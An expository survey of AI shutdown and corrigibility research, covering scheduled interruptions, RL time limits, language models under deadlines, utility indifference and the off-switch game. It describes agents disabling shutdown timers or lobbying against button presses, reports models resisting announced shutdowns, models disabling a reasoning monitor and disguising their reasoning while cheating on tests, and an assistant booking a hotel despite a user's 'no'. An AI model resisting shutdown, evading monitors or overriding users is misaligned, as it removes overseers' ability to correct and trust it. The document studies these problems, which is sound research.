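Some interruptions are known in advance, unlike those from a safety filter, which reacts to what a robot is doing at that moment. At the end of their 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that is off every night from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m., or that is told when an interruption will come and how long it will last. They want this agent to accept the interruption and also plan its work to minimize the damage. A safely interruptible agent can't do this planning, because it acts as if it will never be interrupted again. They write that scheduled interruptions "may require a completely different solution".

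### The nightly-shutdown example

A small decision problem shows what such a solution would have to achieve. It is 1 a.m., and a timer will switch the agent off at 2 a.m. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that the shutdown is certain and final, so nothing the agent might do the next day counts. It has three options:

- Long job: takes two hours and is worth 10 points, but nothing if the shutdown cuts it off.
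- Short job: takes one hour and is worth 4 points.
- Disable the timer: costs 1 point and lets the agent finish the long job, for a total of 9.

The designers want the agent to do the short job. An override-ignoring agent assumes that it will still be running at 3 a.m., so it values the long job at 10, the short job at 4 and disabling the timer at 9. It starts the long job and earns nothing because the shutdown interrupts it. An agent that maximises reward with the shutdown in force values the long job at 0 and the other two options the same, so it disables the timer.

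The competence cost of ignoring the shutdown is therefore 9 points. The agent could recover 4 of them by planning around the shutdown, but it could recover the other 5 only by preventing the shutdown.

Suppose the shutdown comes with probability p. The long job is then worth 10(1 − p) points on average. If the agent can't disable the timer, the short job, worth 4 points, is better when p exceeds 0.6. Above that threshold, an agent that ignores the shutdown loses 10p − 6 points on average.

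| Chance of shutdown | Long job | Short job | Disable the timer | Best if disabling is impossible | Best if disabling is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 | Long job | Long job |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | Long job | Disable |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 9 | Either job | Disable |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Short job | Disable |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 | Short job | Disable |

If the agent can disable the timer, the short job is never the best choice for reward, however likely the shutdown is. Raising the penalty for disabling the timer changes this only if the penalty exceeds 6 points. If the long job were worth 100 points, the penalty would have to exceed 96.

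It doesn't help either to choose which action the software records, as in the whisky example. Depending on that choice, Q-learning either starts the long job and gets 0 or disables the timer and gets 9.

### Time limits in training

Researchers train most learning agents in episodes with a maximum length, so they already interrupt these agents on a schedule. After, say, 1,000 steps, the software resets the environment and the agent starts again. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if the limit is part of the task, the agent should be able to see how much time is left. If the limit exists only to make training more varied, they argue, the agent should learn as if it weren't there.

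Their simplest example of a time limit that is part of the task has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses a point for every step there. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the very last step. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't tell one step in A from another, and if it always makes the same choice there, the best it can do is stay and earn nothing.

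In another task, a car is in a queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a point for reaching it in time. At each step, waiting has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, but a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. With nine steps left, a car that always waits reaches the exit about once in 500 attempts, while one that always overtakes reaches it 13 per cent of the time. With unlimited time, waiting is almost certain to succeed, whereas constant overtaking ends in a crash about 65 per cent of the time. The best choice therefore depends on the time remaining. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to take risks when it needed to, while agents without that information settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

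Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input as a single number made learning more stable and raised scores on many of the tasks. The benefit was clearest without discounting, where agents that couldn't see the remaining time often failed badly. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earned reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain a little extra distance.

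That leap is a good plan only if the limit is real, because the robot falls over just afterwards. When the limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues change the estimate that the agent learns from. With v(s′) for the estimated value of the next state, the new estimate is:

Real ending, such as a fall: r

Any other step, including a timeout: r + γ v(s′)

The second line adds the reward the agent could have earned if the episode had continued. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stays upright and γ is 0.99. If it can stay up indefinitely, being upright is worth 100 points. If the software treats a 200-step limit as a real ending, the same position is worth 87 points at the start of an episode and 1 point on the last step. An agent that can't observe how much time is left learns some average of these values.

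With the corrected estimate, Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one. The method depends on good value estimates for states near the time limit, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions.

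A small grid task illustrates both treatments. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1 point, and episodes last three steps. An agent that observes the remaining time heads for the nearest corner if it can get there and otherwise stays put. An agent that counts reward beyond the limit heads for the 50-point corner from anywhere. A standard Q-learning agent stops counting reward at the limit but can't observe the remaining time. It always walks towards the nearest corner, even when it can't arrive in time, which is wrong whether the task lasts three steps or has no limit.

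This distinction is now part of the standard software. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, used to have a single "done" signal for the end of an episode. Since version 0.26 it has had two. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, and "truncated" usually means that time ran out. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the library's maintainers, gives the correct estimate as

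r + γ (1 − terminated) v(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 at a real ending and 0 otherwise. Using "done" in its place is a mistake, because it discards the future at every timeout. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, time limits are there for practical reasons, such as stopping an agent from wandering in circles forever.

A designer can therefore choose whether an agent plans for a scheduled stop or ignores it by marking the stop as a termination or a truncation. If the 2 a.m. shutdown counts as a truncation, the agent starts the long job at 1 a.m. If it counts as a termination and the agent can see the clock, the agent learns that starting the job at that hour is worthless. This solves the nightly-shutdown example only when the agent cannot affect the timer. Agents could not affect the timer in any of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, so learning to anticipate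 the limit could never lead them to resist it.

### Stopping a language model in the middle of a task

A language model can learn about a shutdown by reading a message, without going through it thousands of times in training. But many interruptions come without notice. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which are fairly small open models, because commercial services don't let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning. They recorded a model's full reasoning on a maths or programming problem, cut it at some point between 10 and 90 per cent of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

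One kind of interruption was a hard stop, a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Answers were generally more accurate the more reasoning the model had completed, so unfinished work had some value, unlike the long job in the nightly-shutdown example. But after early stops on hard problems, the models carried on reasoning inside the answer, which made some answers up to ten times their normal length, so a stop saved less time than it appeared to. When the experimenters forced the models to start writing code at once, the reasoning often continued in the code's comments.

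Asking models to answer faster did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. Most of the new errors came from what Wu and colleagues call "panic", in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately although it has plenty of room to continue. This resembles an agent in the nightly-shutdown example that abandons the long job but doesn't do the short one properly either.

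Training can prepare a model for stops that come at unpredictable times. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model on about 40,000 maths problems. They measured its reasoning in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. They cut the reasoning off after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and each time had the model give its best answer so far. Its reward was

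Σⱼ Pⱼ × (score of the answer after bⱼ tokens),

where Pⱼ is the weight on cut-off point bⱼ. A model earns more under this rule if it reaches a usable answer early.

The resulting model beat one trained by a standard method at every reasoning length Qi and colleagues tested. Part of the improvement came from other changes they made to the training, since a version rewarded only for its final answer, at 8,000 tokens, also beat the standard method at every length. Weighting all four cut-offs equally helped most when the model had little time. The model couldn't influence the cut-offs, so it learned to plan for them and had no opportunity to learn to avoid them.

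Some interruptions change the task instead of ending it. When Wu and colleagues inserted a correction to a problem while a model was working on it, accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent, and it fell most when the correction came late. In many of the failures, the model expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the original problem. When they added a short statement in the model's own voice saying that the user had verified the correction, the loss disappeared on the two easier maths sets and shrank on the harder maths and programming problems.

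Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using agents that carry out tasks on websites. A simulated user changed the request about 60 per cent of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and three open models completed about 23 to 30 per cent. The change hardly affected the number of actions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote on average about 1,700 more tokens per task, and Opus about 140 more. The agents in the comparison runs never received the change, so the results can't separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task.

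### Telling a language model how long it has

A model may exceed a token limit even when it knows the limit. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested three models on problems that each came with one of four token limits, chosen at random. Two of the models, trained with a reward that depended only on correct answers, each solved about 78 per cent of the problems when the limit wasn't enforced. Within a limit of 1,000 tokens, one solved 28 per cent and the other, which had been allowed more tokens for reasoning in training, solved under 4 per cent. These gaps overstate the competence cost, because some problems may need more than 1,000 tokens however well a model plans.

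In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models three quarters of their usual time and a timer they could check. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each finished only a third of the problems in time. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on 40 per cent of the problems. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of zero for late answers and a bonus for correct answers that used the time well. It finished 53 per cent of the AIME problems in time, compared with 30 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a standard model of the same size. The gain in accuracy under the limit was smaller, from 27 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 33 per cent for the trained model.

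How the model is told about the limit also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. When they were told the deadline only at the start, they reached a deal 4 per cent of the time. Showing them the remaining time at every turn raised this to 32 per cent. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns instead, so they could negotiate well enough.

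This resembles Pardo and colleagues' result, since the models did better when given the remaining time. But a message at each turn to act with urgency, with no number in it, worked better. The models evidently had trouble both keeping track of time and using a countdown to decide what to do. The benefit varied between models, and only five of ten comparisons were statistically clear.

### Judging whether a job will fit

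To choose the short job at 1 a.m., an agent also has to know that the long one won't finish before the shutdown. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. In the nightly-shutdown example, the long job takes only twice as long as the short one, so an overestimate of this size could make an agent reject the short job as well.

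The models differed more when the experimenters told them how long to work. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times as long on the same task, and Fable less than twice as long. Nothing stopped a model at the requested time, and a third of Astra's runs went over, mostly by a little. A real shutdown would have cut those runs off, but the models might have planned differently if they had expected one.

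For nearly two thirds of tasks, a model got the same score with the longest time request as with the shortest. An agent that picks a shorter plan because of a deadline may therefore lose less than the 6 points that separate the two jobs in the example.

Models also tend to notice too late that a task won't fit its budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each step how much more of their budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still considered success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Unlike the time forecasts in AgentTime, the models' budget estimates were usually too low. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither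 error is a general rule.

Even these late warnings were useful. Stopping a run the first time a model judged it impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On a box-pushing puzzle, training raised a small model's accuracy at this yes-or-no judgement from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Predicting the resources a run still needed was harder. Even after further training, only 47 per cent of the model's estimated ranges contained the true figure.

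These experiments on limits gave the models no way to get more time, so they tested only the choice between the long job and the short one. A reward for finishing before the deadline would also encourage a model to move the deadline if it could easily do so. Some models have resisted announced shutdowns in tests, which some researchers see as a warning about future systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues, however, that the evidence is limited and may partly reflect unclear instructions.

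## Designs that value a plan as if no interruption came

Some designs let an agent know that an interruption is coming, and even when, but credit each plan with what it would have earned without the interruption. The agent then gains nothing by resisting the interruption or preparing for it, so in the nightly-shutdown example it starts the long job, just as an agent that didn't know about the shutdown would.

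### Paying the agent for what it loses

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI would have a reason to seize the explosives or the person first. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function, which scores each outcome, so that the AI values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. Designers can make this change without understanding what else the function rewards.

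A fixed reward for every shutdown usually doesn't achieve the same thing, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) show in *Corrigibility*. In their model, the agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal reward if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if the fixed reward is low enough, the agent will take an action that reduces its reward but makes a press less likely. If the fixed reward is high enough, the agent will accept a similar loss to make a press more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might even do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

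In the nightly-shutdown example, a payment of between 5 and 6 points would work. The short job and the payment together would be worth more than the 9 points from disabling the timer. With a payment above 6, the agent would do the short job and switch itself off even on nights with no timer, because that would be worth more than the 10 points for the long job. The designer has to know the value of every job to find the range of payments that work, and that range is only as wide as the number of points the agent loses by disabling the timer. If the shutdown is likely but not certain, any payment gives an agent that has finished the short job a reason to switch itself off.

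Armstrong's method calculates a separate payment for each plan. Let p(a) be the probability of an interruption under plan a, N(a) the expected reward if none comes, and S(a) the expected reward if one does. Without a payment, the plan is worth

(1 − p(a)) N(a) + p(a) S(a).

Whenever N(a) is larger than S(a), the agent can raise this total by making interruptions rarer. The correction term, which the agent receives only if the interruption comes, is

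f(a) = N(a) − S(a).

Adding it gives

(1 − p(a)) N(a) + p(a) [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a).

The probability of interruption has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

The agent's beliefs can stay accurate. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) illustrates this with a coin toss. An agent that gets a fixed reward on heads, whatever it bets, will bet on tails at any odds, because its bet only matters if the coin lands tails. It knows that the coin is fair but behaves as if heads were impossible, which the paper calls "effective disbelief".

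For the nightly shutdown, the correction works out as follows.

| Plan | Reward without a shutdown | Reward with it | Correction | Value the agent uses | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long job | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Short job | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the timer | 9 | – | – | 9 | 9 |

The agent leaves the timer alone, since disabling it would lose a point and gain nothing. It starts the long job, and the shutdown interrupts it. The correction credits the agent with 10 points even though the job is unfinished. The competence cost is therefore 9 points, the same as for an agent that ignores the shutdown.

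Smaller preparations go unrewarded too. Suppose the agent could save its work just before 2 a.m., so that an unfinished long job was worth 5 points. That would raise S from 0 to 5 and lower the correction from 10 to 5. If saving took any effort, the agent wouldn't do it.

N(a) is an average over the cases in which no interruption comes, so it is also undefined if the shutdown is certain. Armstrong warns that the calculation then becomes zero divided by zero, and recommends tying the interruption to something truly random, such as a quantum measurement. A timer that failed on one random night in a million would be enough.

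### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a version of the correction that avoids this problem. In the simulation, an agent runs a factory that can build 10 petrol cars per step, worth 2 points each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 point each. People gradually turn against petrol cars and, after step 6, press a button that changes the value of a new petrol car to −2. The agent can lobby to delay the press or bring it forward, but it builds one car fewer in any step when it lobbies.

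Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman's balancing term pays the agent at the moment of the press:

(value of carrying on under the old reward) − (value of carrying on under the new reward).

The agent calculates both values from the situation it is in when people press the button. With this term, it never lobbied, no matter how effective lobbying was, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

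Comparing two imagined futures also removes a bias in the earlier correction. In an example from Soares and colleagues that Holtman simulated, the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if it loses a gamble, then gamble a step's production of 10 cars on getting 20 or none. Under the earlier correction, the agent gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, which yields only 6 cars on average. It did so because it was averaging over the cases without a press, and it had won in all of those. With Holtman's term, it gambled only when the odds were at least even.

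Holtman's agent has exact information about when the button will be pressed, but this has no effect on its investments. In one test, it could halt production at step 6, the last step before the press, to double its future output of petrol cars. It did so, giving up 20 points for an improvement it never used. In another, it could halt production at step 3 to double its future output of electric cars, which the factory would make for eight steps after the press. With the simulator's discount factor of 0.9, this upgrade would have added about 37 points, valued at step 3, in return for the 20 lost by halting production. The agent declined because it valued the upgrade as if the button would never be pressed, and in that case 20 electric cars are worth no more than 10 petrol cars. Holtman accepts this drawback of the design, which suppresses "economically more efficient" planning to gain safety.

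Holtman adds a separate penalty to restore a little preparation. The agent loses 10,000 points in any step that leaves it unable to earn at least 5 points after a press. In one simulation, electric car production was going to fail at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. Only the agent with the penalty gave up the car. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it creates no reason to lobby. But the designer has to choose the minimum, and the agent prepares only enough to meet it, however likely a press is.

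Giving the agent only part of the balancing term is a worse compromise. When Holtman gave it 90 per cent, the agent took some account of what would happen after the button press, but it also began to lobby. In the nightly-shutdown example, giving a fraction k of the correction makes the long job worth 10 × k points, while the short job is still worth 4 and disabling the timer is still worth 9. The agent chooses the long job if k is above 0.9 and disables the timer if k is below 0.9, so it never chooses the short job.

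Indifference is also fragile. If pressing or disabling the button increased car production by 1 per cent, the agent did it. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. The first version of the balancing term had a loophole. The agent could increase its reward by building a device that would wreck electric car production only in the imagined future that the term subtracts. Holtman closed the loophole by changing how the agent calculates that future.

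*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a later design that needs no payments. The agent works out the best action in an imagined world that deliberately differs from the real one, then takes that action in the real one. Holtman uses this to build an emergency stop button. If the imagined world has no 2 a.m. timer, the long job is worth 10 points there and disabling a timer is wasted effort, so the agent still starts the long job.

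### When lack of preparation becomes unsafe

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The fourth requirement can depend on preparing for a press, which isn't on the list, because an agent that plans as if the button didn't exist has no reason to give its helper programs an off switch.

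Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what indifference guarantees. They set three requirements for an agent. It should shut down whenever a person asks. It should make sure the person asks whenever carrying on would be worse for them than a shutdown. And shutting it down should never be harmful on average, so that it can't make itself indispensable. They prove that an agent that meets all three leaves the person no worse off, on average, than under a neutral baseline.

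Utility indifference achieves a weaker version of this, in which the agent obeys the requests it actually receives, if four conditions hold:

- An agent that plans as if no request will come still leaves the person able to judge when to ask.
- Whatever the agent does first, it can still obey afterwards.
- A request and the absence of a request both have some chance of happening.
- Shutting down is harmless whatever the agent has done.

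The second and fourth conditions more or less assume that no preparation is needed. An agent violates the second if it has already handed its work to helpers that can't be stopped, and the fourth if it has left a power grid depending on it. The nightly shutdown, which is certain to happen, violates the third.

The first condition can fail even though the agent doesn't care whether a request comes. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent to continue or to stop. The agent can manipulate the person, who then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. The indifferent agent does this because manipulation directly earns it some reward. The person gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutting the agent down would have given them 0.

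### A free refusal that the agent never uses

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method that turns almost any goal into a version that accepts updates. An update is any change to the agent's goal that arrives through an authorised channel, including a shutdown. The method starts by giving the agent a way to resist updates without losing anything.

First, every action gets a second part, a choice to refuse or accept updates. Here a₀ is an action taken while refusing, and a₁ is the same action taken while accepting. If the agent loses nothing by refusing, it resists updates only through this choice and has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent them in other ways, such as disabling a switch or deceiving a supervisor.

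The second step reverses that choice. Let Q(s, a₀) be the return the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in state s, refuses updates and goes on pursuing that goal. The new reward is

R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ,

where δ is a small positive bonus. An accepting action therefore earns what the refusing version would have been worth, plus the bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before anything happens, and its discount factor is zero. It never weighs later rewards under the new goal, so it has no reason to protect that goal in order to keep collecting them. Long-term planning enters only through Q.

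Hudson illustrates this with a gridworld much like the off-switch world of 2017, except that the agent can also refuse to shut down. The figures below use Hudson's experimental settings: the target is worth 32 points, γ is 0.95, the shutdown tile triggers a request 90 per cent of the time and δ is 8. The route lengths, 10 steps directly and 14 with the detour to the button, are invented.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
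|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Go directly, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If the designers removed the option to refuse, it would press the button, since 15.6 is more than 1.9. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts shutdown, and it would make the same choice with any positive bonus.

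The agent needs an estimate of Q(s, a₀), so it has to learn what happens when no update takes effect. It can learn this only if some requests fail during training, as with the safely interruptible robot. Hudson suggests making the accepting action accept only some of the time.

### Gridworlds, fruit and cheating programmers

The experiment had two shutdown tiles, one authorised and one not. Hudson wanted the agent to obey the authorised tile and disable the other. Each method had 64 training runs. In the two test worlds where the authorised tile was active, the transformed agent accepted its shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the tile issued a request. A standard learner accepted in 6 to 8 per cent of runs and usually refused. Extra rewards for shutting down raised this to 9 per cent at most. A learner that could not refuse disabled the authorised tile in 63 and 80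 per cent of runs. When that tile was off from the start, the transformed agent always reached the target.

In a second gridworld, the agent earned a point for every fruit it picked. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that made the agent avoid unripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted 98 per cent of these updates, compared with 5 per cent for the standard learner.

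The learner that couldn't refuse mostly left the supervised fruit alone and kept picking unsupervised, unripe fruit. It picked about 10.9 fruits, compared with 2.4 for the transformed agent, whose update came after about two steps of a 32-step test. These totals appear to leave out fruit picked after the update. The transformed agent therefore gave up a good deal by the original goal, but the other learner got its extra fruit by avoiding supervision, which is a form of resistance.

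Hudson also tried the transformation as a prompt for three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave each model 64 programming problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating, and told it to cheat. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and that nobody would run the code if the monitor detected the plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so on 73 per cent of the problems. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

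With the transformed goal, the models still wrote cheating code that passed the tests on 92 per cent of the problems, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. They planned as if the monitor were off but left it on, so almost none of their code would have run. No honest solution existed, so they had no acceptable way to do better. The prompt also told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the result mainly shows that they can follow such an instruction. Hudson expects the transformation to be more robust if applied in training, but hasn't tested this on language models.

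### Equal performance up to the first signal

Hudson describes the transformation as working "without sacrificing performance". The theorem behind this is narrower. Let T be the step at which the first update request arrives. If the environment responds in the same way to both agents, and the original goal doesn't value its own survival, then

V_T(original agent) = V_T(transformed agent),

where V_T is the expected return under the original goal, counted only up to T. Hudson's discussion of the theorem puts it accurately: there is no penalty "when no updates are requested".

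In the nightly-shutdown example, T is 2 a.m. The original agent starts the long job and refuses to shut down, so it has earned nothing by 2 a.m. and has 10 points an hour later. The transformed agent values the long job at 10 + δ, the short job at 4 + δ and disabling the timer at 9 + δ, so it also starts the long job, but it shuts down at 2 a.m. The theorem holds because both agents have zero points at T, although an agent that did the short job would have had 4 by then.

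In a second result, Hudson states that no other corrigible goal performs better, but measures performance in a world where the agent's goal survives every update. That measure corresponds to J, the return without overrides, whereas the competence cost depends on J̃, the return with overrides.

Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal also rules out preparing for a shutdown. A goal qualifies only if guaranteeing that it would survive updates would never change which actions are best. An agent that does the short job because of the shutdown, and would otherwise do the long one, fails this test even if it never touches the timer. The transformed goal is therefore the best only among goals that don't lead agents to prepare. Hudson objects that a rival design, which compares only outcomes of equal length, can lower performance, but the transformation can lower it too.

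Stopping the count of reward at the first signal makes sense if the update corrects a mistake. When people replace a faulty goal, they lose nothing if the agent misses the reward it would have earned under that goal. But a nightly shutdown is not evidence that the goal is wrong, and the designers still want the job done.

The best defense of Hudson's approach is that designers can write the preparation into the original goal. Hudson makes this argument about two of Carey and Everitt's concerns, keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless. The extension to helper agents similarly adds a penalty for creating helpers that won't accept updates. This assumes a known list of the actions that create such helpers.

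This reply works for the nightly shutdown. Suppose the goal counts only work finished by 2 a.m. The long job is then worth 0, the short job 4, and disabling the timer −1, because tampering loses a point and the agent still finishes too late. After the transformation, the agent does the short job and accepts the shutdown. It earns the 4 points that an acceptable plan can earn and has no reason to disable the timer.

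Here, though, the designers anticipate the interruption, not the agent. If they cancel one night's shutdown and forget to change the goal, the agent still does the short job and loses 6 points. They also have to know about the interruption in advance, which is easy when a timer causes it and much harder when a driver brakes whenever the car feels too fast.

When a shutdown is uncertain, the designers could multiply the value of late work by a fixed number, such as 0.1 if they expect a shutdown on nine nights out of ten. The long job would then be worth 1 point and disabling the timer 0, so the agent would do the short job. The number has to stay fixed because if the goal used the actual chance that the timer won't go off, the agent could raise that chance to 1 by disabling the timer, which would then be worth 9 points again.

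## Designs that treat an override as information

Indifferent agents leave the off switch alone but don't plan for a shutdown. Other designs leave the agent unsure what its user wants, so an override is evidence that its plan was a mistake. Such an agent can expect an override and plan for it, and still want it to remain possible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this approach alongside indifference and ignoring shutdown altogether.

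### A robot that gains from its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* reduces the idea to one robot, one user and one proposed action. The robot's goal is to earn reward for the user, but only the user knows what the action is worth. Call that value U. The robot has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the user (for example by disabling the off switch), which earns U.
- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
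- Propose the action and wait. The user then either allows it, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the user knows which it is and chooses accordingly, the options are worth

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot expects the user to switch it off four times in ten, and only when its action would lose 20 points. Its expected score is therefore 8 points higher if it waits for the user than if it disables the switch.

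Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the user always chooses well, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The proof depends on a link between the user's decision and U. A user who tossed a coin would allow half of the good actions and half of the bad ones, so waiting would be worth half of the action's expected value of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The paper compares such a user to lightning. If whatever stops the robot is unrelated to the value of the action, waiting is never better than both acting and switching off.

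### Users who make mistakes and robots that are nearly sure

Let p be the robot's probability that the action is worth +10, and let ε be the chance that the user makes the wrong choice. Waiting is then worth

10p(1 − ε) − 20(1 − p)ε.

| p | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 5% errors | Wait, 20% errors | Error rate above which waiting isn't best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 43% |
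| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 2% |

Above the limit in the top row, the robot switches itself off. Above the limits in the other two rows, it bypasses the user, which the design was meant to prevent.

Feedback also has to demand little of the user. With a perfect user, waiting beats acting by 2 points when p is 0.9 but by only 0.2 when p is 0.99. If each question takes half a point's worth of the user's time and attention, a robot that is 99 per cent sure won't ask.

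Real users probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* models this with a user who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic user. With β = 5, the user wrongly stops a +10 action 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows a −20 action 2 per cent of the time. In the first example, waiting is still worth 5.1 points with this user.

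If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because users don't overrule it at random, and the second is what it would lose if they did. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of user error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

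Sometimes the robot should refuse to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The extra uncertainty would give the robot more reason to wait but make it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

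### Neth's hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can lead an AI assistant to act without asking its user. In its example, the assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and considers every value of the booking from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the user never gives a misleading answer. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Users might mislead it because of a bad connection, through self-deception or for strategic reasons.

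Such an assistant is still willing to hear the user's answer. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, it would book the hotel even after hearing "no", because the refusal is too likely to be a mistake. Neth uses this case to distinguish learning from deferring. An agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer, and the theorem that free information never hurts doesn't cover giving up options. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases, for example, sometimes prefer not to learn.

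One reply is that an assistant with good reason to be confident should overrule a probable mistake. Neth accepts this when the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers can't write down a correct reward function, and writing down correct starting beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard.

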